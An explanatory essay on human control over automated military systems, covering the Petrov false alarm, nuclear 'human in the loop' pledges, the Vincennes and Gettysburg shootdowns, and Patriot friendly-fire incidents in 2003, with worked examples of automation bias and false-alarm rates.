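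The third alarm was Soviet. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a warning bunker south of Moscow, at a time of high tension over American plans to put new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Satellites reported the launch of five American missiles. The usual explanation is that their sensors had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

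Petrov knew the system's faults better than most officers because his regular job was to fine-tune its software. The satellite network had gone into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). During the episode, which lasted only minutes, he reported a false alarm because he distrusted the network and reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. *Physics Today* notes that ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

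Horowitz's claim that war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine is probably too strong. The computer had already sent its alarm up the chain of command, where several more levels would have examined it, and Soviet forces would probably have waited for actual explosions before retaliating. Petrov couldn't be sure of any of that when he picked up the phone.

### What an automatic response would have done

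Whether a machine would have launched in these cases depends on the signal that triggers it.

| Rule for automatic launch | 1979 | 1980 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning screen reports an attack | Launch | Launch | Launch |
| Satellites and radars both detect missiles | Probably no launch | No launch | No launch |
| Sensors detect nuclear explosions and Moscow does not answer | No launch | No launch | No launch |

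A computer comparing sensor reports might not have detected the 1979 false alarm, because a simulated attack can include matching false reports from every kind of sensor. NORAD's staff avoided this problem by asking the radar sites directly.

Perimeter's rule, in the bottom row, would not have triggered a launch in any of the three cases. But this is only weak evidence that the system was safe, since none of the alarms involved an explosion, and the system might have misread an explosion from some other cause as a nuclear attack.

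The alarms also don't prove that people are better than machines at judging a warning. A simple program that compared the screen with the satellites and radars would have stood down much faster than Strategic Air Command did on 6 June. But an automatic launch could not be undone, whereas a person who wrongly starts a bomber's engines can switch them off. An automatic launch system would also have to be extraordinarily accurate. Podvig reports that in 1979 and 1980 real physical signals led to some 1,500 to 2,000 missile conferences a year. A machine that misclassified one in a thousand of these as an attack would have launched about every six to eight months.

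People caught all three errors, but in peacetime. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the outcome might have been more dangerous during a crisis, or if a Soviet missile test had coincided with one of the American alarms. When reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their screens and respond in kind, an official said only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. If machines controlled the response on both sides, such an exchange of alerts could lead to what writers now call a flash war, in which automated systems escalate before people can intervene.

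### Promises of human control

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists seven nuclear-armed states that had made some statement in favour of human control over nuclear weapons by July 2026: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. It has no entry for North Korea or for Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

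The statements differ in how much they cover. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" should cover the warning data that went wrong in 1979 and 1980. The Trump administration repeated the American promise in May 2026. Russia says that human judgement plays "a decisive role" and that its highest leaders keep strict oversight. That is hard to reconcile with Perimeter, if the system still exists, because it is meant for a situation in which those leaders are gone.

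China agreed with the United States in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, a Chinese white paper mentioned only human control of "relevant weapons systems". In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, Saalman (2026) treats this return to vaguer wording as a sign that China's position could change. She also found Indian officials reluctant to discuss nuclear uses of AI, let alone make commitments. In February 2026, the month her survey appeared, India's foreign secretary declared that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. Pakistan supports the principle and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it.

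There is no agreed definition of what human control requires, and the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to enforce it. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the American-Chinese statement "low-hanging fruit", on the grounds that leaders were never likely to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are less confident of this, citing the Soviet "dead hand" as a precedent and arguing that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

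### Which AI risks are well founded?

In his *Texas National Security Review* article, Horowitz examines several ways AI could make nuclear war more likely. He does not rank them, because he thinks the evidence is too thin to show whether AI will raise the danger at all. He gives the arguments on both sides.

Early warning is closest to the cases above. Developers would have to train an AI warning system largely on simulated attacks, since there are no real ones, and an enemy might hack or deceive it. Operators might also trust it too much, a tendency called automation bias. In experiments that Horowitz cites, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid had missed, and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. But armed forces test such systems strictly,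 and software that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think.

Another worry is that AI could help find the submarines and mobile launchers that a country relies on for retaliation, which would tempt its leaders to fire first. Horowitz points out that an attacker who finds a launcher still has to pass its position to a weapon and strike before it moves, and has to do so for nearly all the launchers at once. Underwater drones have limited power and struggle to communicate, so tracking submarines continuously would be difficult even with much better software.

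He also considers uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons, such as Poseidon, the nuclear torpedo that Russia says it is developing. These could stay at sea for long periods and make retaliation more certain, but nobody would be aboard to use their judgement if something went wrong. Most states would probably not accept the loss of control, though he concedes that Russia is a large exception. Finally, conventional war could become so fast that leaders adopt launch on warning or authorize commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. But he notes that nuclear-armed states already plan for sudden conventional defeat.

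The danger in early warning seems the best founded of these, because similar failures have already happened with much simpler computers. The fear that AI will expose every submarine depends on several other technologies improving too.

Horowitz expects the danger to change with experience. People tend to trust a new technology too much. After some failures they may trust it too little, and their trust matches how well it works only later. He thinks the most important influence on the danger is whether a state believes it could still retaliate after a first strike. The more confident it is, the less reason it has to take risks with AI. Perimeter fits this view, since the Soviet Union built it out of fear of losing its leadership. But confidence is a limited safeguard, since the United States had submarines that were very hard to find and still kept the option of launching its land-based missiles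 under attack.

His argument also suggests that promises of human control will be hardest to obtain from the states where they matter most. He names North Korea and possibly Pakistan as states that might be tempted to automate because their forces are vulnerable, though Pakistan has endorsed the principle of human control.

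## Aegis warships: Iran Air 655 in 1988 and the Red Sea in 2024

Governments have been reluctant to let a machine launch nuclear missiles, but by 1980 the US Navy had a gun that could shoot down an incoming missile by itself. Navies automated their defences early because, by the earlier calculation, a ship had only 25 to 75 seconds to stop a sea-skimming missile after it came over the horizon. In October 1967, small Egyptian boats near Port Said showed the danger by sinking the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-made missiles.

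Automation also seemed safer at sea than on land, because the open ocean has few civilians and little besides missiles that moves like one. But airline routes covered at least half of the Persian Gulf in 1988, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), and friendly jets come and go all day around an aircraft carrier. American cruisers have fired at the wrong aircraft in both places.

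### Phalanx and Aegis

Phalanx, a warship's last defence, combines a search radar, a tracking radar and a six-barrelled 20 mm gun on one mounting. The search radar picks up an object, and a computer checks whether its speed and course make it a threat. The tracking radar then follows it while the gun fires. In automatic mode, the system does all of this without an order. The gun is effective to roughly 1.5 km, which a missile flying at 300 m/s covers in five seconds, so an operator would hardly have time to approve each burst. The crew instead decides when to switch on automatic mode and when to hold fire.

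Phalanx reacts to how an object moves and does not identify it. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to decoy an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, fired at the strips, and several rounds hit the Missouri.

Aegis, which entered service in 1983, connects a ship's radar, computers and long-range missiles. The radar steers its beams electronically instead of turning an antenna, so it can search the sky while tracking more than a hundred objects. Operators sit at consoles in the combat information centre, a dark room where the captain watches the battle on large screens.

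The crew chooses how much of an engagement to automate. In manual mode, people carry out each step. In semi-automatic mode, the computer works out which weapon to use and when, and an operator orders the launch. A more automatic setting prepares nearly everything but still requires a person to act before the missile leaves. In the fully automatic mode, often called Auto-Special, Aegis fires at anything that meets conditions the crew entered beforehand, unless someone stops it with a switch. Only this last mode puts the human on the loop instead of in it. (The names and details have varied between versions.)

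The Navy calls these preset conditions "doctrine". They are if-then rules based on an object's distance, speed, height and course, and many only sort or label objects. On the cruiser USS Vincennes in July 1988, one rule alerted the crew to aircraft approaching between 15 and 30 nautical miles away. Another labelled unidentified aircraft as assumed enemies if they were flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 to 2,200 knots.

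### Identifying an aircraft by its transponder

Radar shows where an aircraft is but not whose it is, so ships also use a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The ship transmits a coded radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies automatically. Modes 1 and 2 carry military codes. Mode 3, which airliners also use, carries a four-digit number assigned by air traffic control. Mode 4 and its successor, Mode 5, use encrypted replies that only friendly forces should be able to give.

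A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but an aircraft that doesn't send one might be an enemy, an airliner or a friend with a broken transponder. Replies in the unencrypted modes are weak evidence either way. Iranian military aircraft had used Modes 1, 2 and 3 and had at times followed airline routes.

### Seven minutes on 3 July 1988

The Vincennes was in the Gulf because the United States was protecting tankers during the Iran-Iraq War. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet mistakenly hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the Stark never fired back. The US government then reminded its captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. In late June 1988 Iran moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners also used, and American intelligence warned of a possible attack around the 4 July weekend. The task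 force told its ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

On the morning of 3 July the Vincennes and another frigate were fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. At 10:17 local time Iran Air 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes late. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, reconstructed what followed from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. (A nautical mile is 1.85 km, and 1,000 feet is about 300 m.)

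| Local time | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded height (feet) | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 | Radar detects the aircraft over the runway |
| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 | First radio warning |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military transponder code and a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
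| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | Soon afterwards, an operator reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24:05 | 12 | 12,400 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | 10 | 12,950 | Two missiles leave the ship |
| 10:24:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The missiles hit, killing all 290 people on board |

The aircraft climbed steadily until the missiles hit it, and its transponder sent only a civilian code, 6760. The ship's crew believed it had sent an F-14's code and was diving towards them.

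Fogarty had a fairly good explanation for the false code. The operator was reading transponders with a separate device that did not follow the aircraft automatically. For almost 90 seconds it stayed set to receive replies from the area around the runway, and by then the airliner was several miles away. Radio signals were travelling unusually far that day because of atmospheric conditions, so the code could have come from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. The main Aegis computer never recorded that code for the airliner.

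The imagined descent is harder to explain. The petty officer who reported it had given correct heights until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, and his own display would have shown it climbing. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have confused the aircraft's distance, which was decreasing, with its height. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts new information to fit that belief.

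Another possibility is that someone looked up the wrong aircraft. Aegis first assigned the airliner track number 4474, then changed it to 4131 to match a nearby frigate, USS Sides. A British destroyer soon reused 4474 for a friendly jet more than 100 miles away. An operator on the Vincennes selected that track for five seconds, when the jet was flying at 448 knots. Members of the crew later remembered the airliner at about 445 knots, although it never went much above 385. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up because no other aircraft had shared the number 4131, but someone could still have looked up the old number. That mistake would not explain why several people remembered a descent.

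### Who decided to fire?

Captain Will Rogers learned of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He was also directing the gunboat battle, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment onto the floor around him. He held fire at 20 miles because his ship had detected no radar signals from the supposed fighter. His missiles became less effective inside 10 miles, and an aircraft flying at 380 knots goes from 20 miles to 10 in about 95 seconds. Rogers waited for most of that time, but the main new information he received was the false report that the aircraft was descending.

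People, not Aegis, identified the aircraft and decided to fire. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. But the system's design did contribute to the shootdown. The large screens could not show altitude, so Rogers relied on what people told him, and the separate transponder reader needed adjusting by hand.

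Having people in the loop did not prevent the error. One operator's F-14 report went to the rest of the team and to Rogers's air-warfare adviser, who passed it to the task force commander in Bahrain. The commander agreed to the shot as long as the ship warned the aircraft first, but he had no data to check what it was. The adviser could have checked the reported descent on the console in front of him. One officer said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it. On the Sides, about 18 miles away, an operator had concluded that the aircraft was an airliner carrying pilgrims. He said he told a superior, who did not remember hearing it.

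The aircraft did not answer the Vincennes's warnings, which seemed to confirm that it was a threat. The ship sent five warnings on a military frequency, which airliners do not normally monitor, and four on the civilian distress frequency. The pilot was probably too busy talking to air traffic control to listen to the distress channel. The ship's crew could not hear those conversations because American ships in the Gulf had only one radio for civilian frequencies, and retuning it could take an hour.

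Whether Aegis would have done better in fully automatic mode depends on its firing rules. It would not have fired on a climbing airliner under a rule meant for low, fast missiles. But if it had followed Rogers's original plan, to fire at 20 miles if the aircraft ignored warnings, it would have shot down the airliner more than a minute earlier than the crew did.

### Doubts about the Navy's investigation

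On the day of the shooting, President Reagan called it "a proper defensive action" (Reagan Library, 1988). Fogarty's investigation showed that much of what the crew had reported was wrong, but he found no negligence by anyone in the Navy. He worked for Central Command, which oversaw the task force that had approved the shot, so he was judging a decision in which his own command had taken part.

His evidence was also limited on the most important points. The tapes showed which buttons most operators had pressed, but not what Rogers and his two main advisers had done at their consoles. Iran did not provide the airliner's flight recorders.

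The ship's position caused a longer dispute. In its first warning to the airliner, the Vincennes said it was in international waters. A fuller version of the investigation, declassified later, contains a one-line finding that the ship entered Iranian territorial waters during the gunfight. The rules allowed this if the ship was pursuing attackers who were still dangerous, but if it was already in Iranian waters when it gave the warning, the warning was false. In 1992 the journalists John Barry and Roger Charles, writing in *Newsweek*, accused the Navy of covering up where the ship had been. David Carlson, who had commanded the Sides, argued publicly that the Vincennes had been too aggressive.

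Even the senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about the effect of the false report that the aircraft was descending. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it changed the outcome, because the aircraft was still approaching from a military airfield during a battle and ignoring warnings. If Crowe was right, almost any airliner on that route could have been shot down, which reflects worse on the Navy's rules than on one petty officer. Fogarty nevertheless recommended leaving the rules of engagement unchanged, although Crist ordered a correction to the instruction that labelled every aircraft from Iran an assumed enemy.

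Crowe put the main blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. The Pentagon also faulted Commander Lustig for not properly verifying the information he gave the captain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. But U.S. Department of Defense records show that the defense secretary ordered the withdrawal of a censure Crist had given one officer.

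### The Gettysburg fires at its own side

In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, was escorting the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack the Navy there more than 200 times since October 2023, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Gettysburg entered the area on 18 December and shot down one of the Truman's jets four days later.

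Its crew had better means of identifying friendly aircraft than the crew of the Vincennes had. Besides encrypted IFF, American ships and aircraft share a data link called Link 16, on which each aircraft regularly broadcasts its identity and position. But Air Force Times reports that both systems had been failing for weeks. Link 16 had "noticeably degraded" and suffered regular outages, and the strike group had left faults in the IFF system largely unaddressed.

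Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* explains that the Gettysburg reduced its radar coverage while landing a helicopter shortly before the incident. The combat information centre also changed shifts while the jets were returning to the carrier. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault, so the jets looked to them like unknown contacts.

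USS Gettysburg's crew mistook two F/A-18s for cruise missiles and fired at both, according to Militarnyi's *Fighter Jets Mistaken for Missiles*. The first missile destroyed its target, but the two aviators ejected safely, according to a Central Command statement quoted in Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the second missile narrowly missed the other jet, whose crew nearly ejected. A Business Insider report reposted by Ubirata Online adds that the cruiser targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

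The confusion is easier to understand than it sounds. A jet returning to its carrier loses height as it flies towards the ships, and so may an anti-ship missile. Suppose that IFF and Link 16 each fail to identify one returning jet in 20, for unrelated reasons. With both systems working, the ship will see an unidentified friend once in 400 flights. Without IFF, this will happen once in 20, which on a busy carrier could be every night. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will keep treating an unidentified contact as something rare and suspicious. (The figures are invented.)

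The Navy released its findings on 4 December 2025, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). In its summary, the Navy blames too little training with the rest of the strike group, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means that subordinates keep speaking up when they think a superior is making a mistake. The investigators also found that "multiple data points" should have shown the crew that the jets were friendly, The Washington Times reports.

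A person again made the decision to fire. Particle News' *Navy reports fault training maintenance and leadership in USS Truman mishaps*, an unsigned digest and so a weaker source, reports that investigators called the captain's decision neither reasonable nor prudent. It also mentions the strain of a high pace of operations, though the Navy's summary does not list fatigue as a cause. The public recommendations, which cover all four accidents of the Truman's deployment, are vague. The Navy is reviewing some systems and operations and will train its people more, according to Erius Mag's *Navy finds 'substandard' practices, knowledge and other failures caused carrier incidents* (2025).

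### What 36 years changed

The airliner was outside every American network, and the Vincennes's crew had to guess what it was from limited evidence, whereas the F/A-18s were on the same network as the Gettysburg, which fired at them. Networking had made identification much easier on an ordinary night, but it had also given the Gettysburg's crew something new to depend on. The capability-vulnerability paradox arose here without enemy action, since none of the causes listed by the Navy involves Houthi interference.

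The crews also misused their equipment in different ways. On the Vincennes, the displays showed the aircraft's altitude correctly, but people believed a colleague instead. Defense-Aerospace reports that the Gettysburg's crew relied on displays that were less accurate than they assumed and did not know which identification functions were working. The Gettysburg crew's error is closer to automation bias, which also affected Patriot missile crews in Iraq. Telling sailors to trust the machine more would have helped in 1988 but might have made things worse in 2024.

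Both captains had to decide quickly with incomplete information, although better information was available on their ships. On the Vincennes, one officer mentioned an airliner once and nobody pursued it. The Navy criticised the same lack of forceful backup 36 years later. Neither crew had trained enough for its situation. The Vincennes had left home early and missed two exercises meant to prepare ships for the Gulf. The officer at its air-warfare console had not completed his qualification, and in the last minute before launch he repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons while his screen displayed "SELECT WEAPON".

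Some of Fogarty's recommendations in 1988 were more specific than what the Navy has made public about the Gettysburg. He asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the transponder reader follow the selected aircraft. He also suggested missile exercises in which some of the target drones flew like airliners, so that crews would practise holding fire.

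## Patriot missiles and friendly fire in Iraq, 2003

US Army crews mistook friendly jets for missiles two decades before the Gettysburg's crew did. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Between those two incidents, an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles in this war, not aircraft, but both of the jets it shot down had appeared on its screens as missiles.

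### How Patriot classifies a track

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a set of launchers and a control station where operators watch tracks on screens. Voice and data links normally connect it to a battalion headquarters, which coordinates several batteries, and to the Air Force controllers who give permission to fire.

The computer classifies tracks largely by how they move. A short-range ballistic missile follows a high arc and falls very fast, while an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal, flies straight at the battery. The computer compares each track with stored criteria for these threats, checks whether the object has answered an IFF signal, and displays the matching symbol. An aircraft that moves enough like a missile and gives no IFF reply therefore appears to the operators as a missile.

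Patriot's semi-automatic mode keeps a human in the loop, while its automatic mode puts the human on the loop. An operator can also abort a missile in flight. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). The paper describes the automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence an engagement.

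### Why ballistic missiles led to automation

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, the risk of hitting the wrong object hardly mattered. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among airliners, friendly jets and drones. Hawley's early studies supported the view that its automatic mode was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning the software could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told crews not to use that mode.

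Ballistic missiles changed this. From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ones, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews used it against Iraqi Scuds. Suppose the radar picks up a missile 60 km away, falling at 1,500 m/s, and the battery has to hit it at least 15 km out. The missile covers the 45 km between in 30 seconds. If tracking takes 8 seconds and the interceptor needs 15 to reach the meeting point, 7 seconds remain for a decision. That is less than the ten seconds the operator needed in the earlier ship example, and several missiles may arrive together. (The figures are invented.)

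Patriot crews reported some near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, but the Army was pleased with the automatic mode. Hawley writes that the Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and the navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry's findings. The aircraft had just begun its descent when the battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming directly at the Patriot crew. The Patriot crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no answer, and had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

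The stored criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the aircraft would probably have been reclassified as its path changed.

IFF failed on both sides. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used.

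The battery also lacked its normal communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. Without a data link, they could not see the wider air picture. The board considered it likely that a better picture would have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly even without a working transponder. By "autonomous", the board meant that the battery was operating apart from its headquarters, not that the machine chose its own targets.

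The lack of a network link may also explain the missing Mode 1 codes, since the board believed that isolation might have made them harder to obtain. The loss of the air picture mattered more, though. If a power failure had shut down the whole transponder, the Tornado could not have answered in any mode. Data from other radars did not depend on the transponder, and it was the check the crew most needed. Without it, they had little to judge by except the Patriot system's own classification of the aircraft.

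The American account was shorter and less critical of the Army. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), officials blamed the Tornado's transponder, and investigators found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it counted the rules themselves among eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot and how the Army used it.

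The battery's operating mode is less clear. The British summary describes the crew deciding to fire and launching the missile, as in semi-automatic mode, but Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

The next day, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, tracking it closely enough to guide a missile. This time it was the pilot who misidentified a friendly force, taking the battery for an enemy one. He fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Central Command did not say in its statement what the pilot's instruments had shown or how long he had to decide.

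The historian Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*, reported that Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft often enough to raise aircrews' stress. Some crews had to manoeuvre violently and radio a control plane to get the battery to stop.

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before a battery fired. Hawley says they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. This precaution failed on 2 April near Karbala, when a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White in his F/A-18.

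There are two accounts of how it happened. In Hawley's, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only for them to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor turned on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed on the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby.

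The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different sequence from Central Command's summary. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the headquarters, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery detected the jet and also labelled it a missile. Each report made the others more confident, and the headquarters ordered two launches. The summary did not explain why a jet had looked like a much faster missile.

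In both accounts the system displayed a ballistic missile, and neither gives the time available for a decision. They differ on whether the headquarters intended to fire. Central Command's version is the official finding, but Hawley worked on the Army's later assessment, and his version explains the false track, which Central Command's summary does not. It would also explain why IFF did not help, since no aircraft was at the false track's position to answer a query.

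In Central Command's account, the network made the mistake worse. The batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so a single flaw or source of interference could have misled both. In that case, the second report added almost no independent evidence. The battery that shot down the Tornado had too few links to other units, whereas these crews shared an error over their links until it seemed to be confirmed.

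### When nearly everything in the sky is friendly

A Defense Science Board task force (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and identified three main weaknesses. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar planes did not share a common air picture, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, did not suit the conditions in Iraq.

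In 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile.

A simpler example shows why the ratio matters, even with far more missiles per flight than in Iraq. Suppose 4,000 friendly flights and 10 missiles come within range. The system wrongly labels 1% of the flights as missiles and correctly labels 95% of the missiles. On average, this gives

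false alarms = 4,000 × 0.01 = 40

true alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

Of the 49.5 alarms, 9.5, or 19%, are real. An operator who approves every alarm because the system "detects 95% of missiles" will be wrong about four times in five. For at least half of the alarms to be real, the system could mislabel no more than about one flight in 420.

Patriot did much better than this. It shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. Its false-alarm rate was higher, because crews dismissed some of the alarms. A reporter named Riggs, whose account the AI Incident Database reprints, was in a command post when a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" Riggs said the screens sometimes showed missiles that did not exist and sometimes labelled friendly aircraft as missiles. Although shootdowns of friendly aircraft were rare per sortie, they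 made up two of Patriot's 11 engagements by Hawley's count. The Defense Science Board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to occur.

The same software's alarms would usually be right in the war for which the Army had designed the automatic mode. If 100 missiles arrived among 400 friendly flights, the same error rates would produce 95 true alarms and 4 false ones, so a crew that approved every alarm would be right 96% of the time. A test that measures only how well the software detects missiles cannot show whether a crew should trust its alarms, because that also depends on how many friendly aircraft are flying for each missile.

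### Why crews trusted the screen

The Patriot crews followed a machine's wrong advice, one of the effects of automation bias in the experiments Horowitz cited. Hawley reports that "automation misuse", by which he means unwarranted trust in automation and too much reliance on it, was a major contributor to the shootdowns.

People easily fall into the habit of trusting a reliable system without checking it. When they do check, the system is nearly always right, so the checks come to seem pointless and gradually stop. Watching a screen on which nothing unusual happens is also hard mental work, and people do it badly. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". When an alarm sounds, the operator first has to work out what has been going on, which takes up part of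 that minute.

Hawley argues that automation requires more expertise, not less. Operators who rarely control an engagement themselves lose practice, yet the cases left for them are the unusual ones that the software handles worst. The Army instead trained its crews for speed. The Ministry of Defence says crews learned to engage early and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. The Army's inquiry criticised "rote drills". Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even with someone at the console.

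He had been making this case for years, including in an unpublished 1992 paper, a version of which appeared after the war as Hawley, Mares and Giammanco's *The Human Side of Automation* (2005). He concedes that researchers in his field can predict what kinds of error will occur but not when or how often. He is naturally inclined to see the shootdowns as proof that he was right, but the British board and the Defense Science Board also criticised the way crews were trained to trust the system.

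Automation bias explains the Tornado shootdown less well than it first appears to. The crew checked the system's label by sending an IFF query, and the lack of a reply seemed to confirm it. They had almost no evidence against it. A second operator would not necessarily have added any. A Raytheon executive explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that during a battle, both operators look at the same display and confirm targets together. Two people can catch a mistaken button press this way, but an error in the display would mislead them both. The Army, more than the crew, seems to have placed too much trust in the system.

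*Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, looks for an even earlier cause in how the Pentagon buys software. Under the usual "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements first, contractors build the system, and soldiers try it near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. Recalling one error-prone early Patriot interface, Hawley said, "An insect could land on it even and change the settings." The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money. The anecdote helps explain why known problems can survive until a war, though it does not show that a bad interface caused the 2003 shootdowns.

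### Would manual control have let missiles through?

The Army's main defence of Patriot was that it had worked. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* claimed that the system had intercepted all nine missiles it engaged and "undoubtedly saved many lives". The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and a probable ninth, but agreed that none of the missiles had caused damage or deaths. The missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight, which made them easier to intercept.

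Missing a missile can be much deadlier than shooting down a friendly jet. In 1991 a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers, more than nine times as many people as died in the Patriot incidents of 2003. Patriot failed to intercept the Scud because of a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. In 2003 commanders also feared chemical warheads. Burnham's *Friendly fire incidents will be investigated* quotes Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, who ran the air campaign, calling chemical or biological attack "a very real threat".

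The harm from a manual check depends on how long it takes. Suppose the crew in the earlier example examines every alarm, rejects 90% of the false ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the real ones. False alarms that lead to a shot fall from 40 to 4, while the number of missiles engaged falls only from 9.5 to about 9. The check is worthwhile if the crew has time to finish it, but if half of the missiles arrive too fast for that, only about 4.5 are engaged and the other five or so get through.

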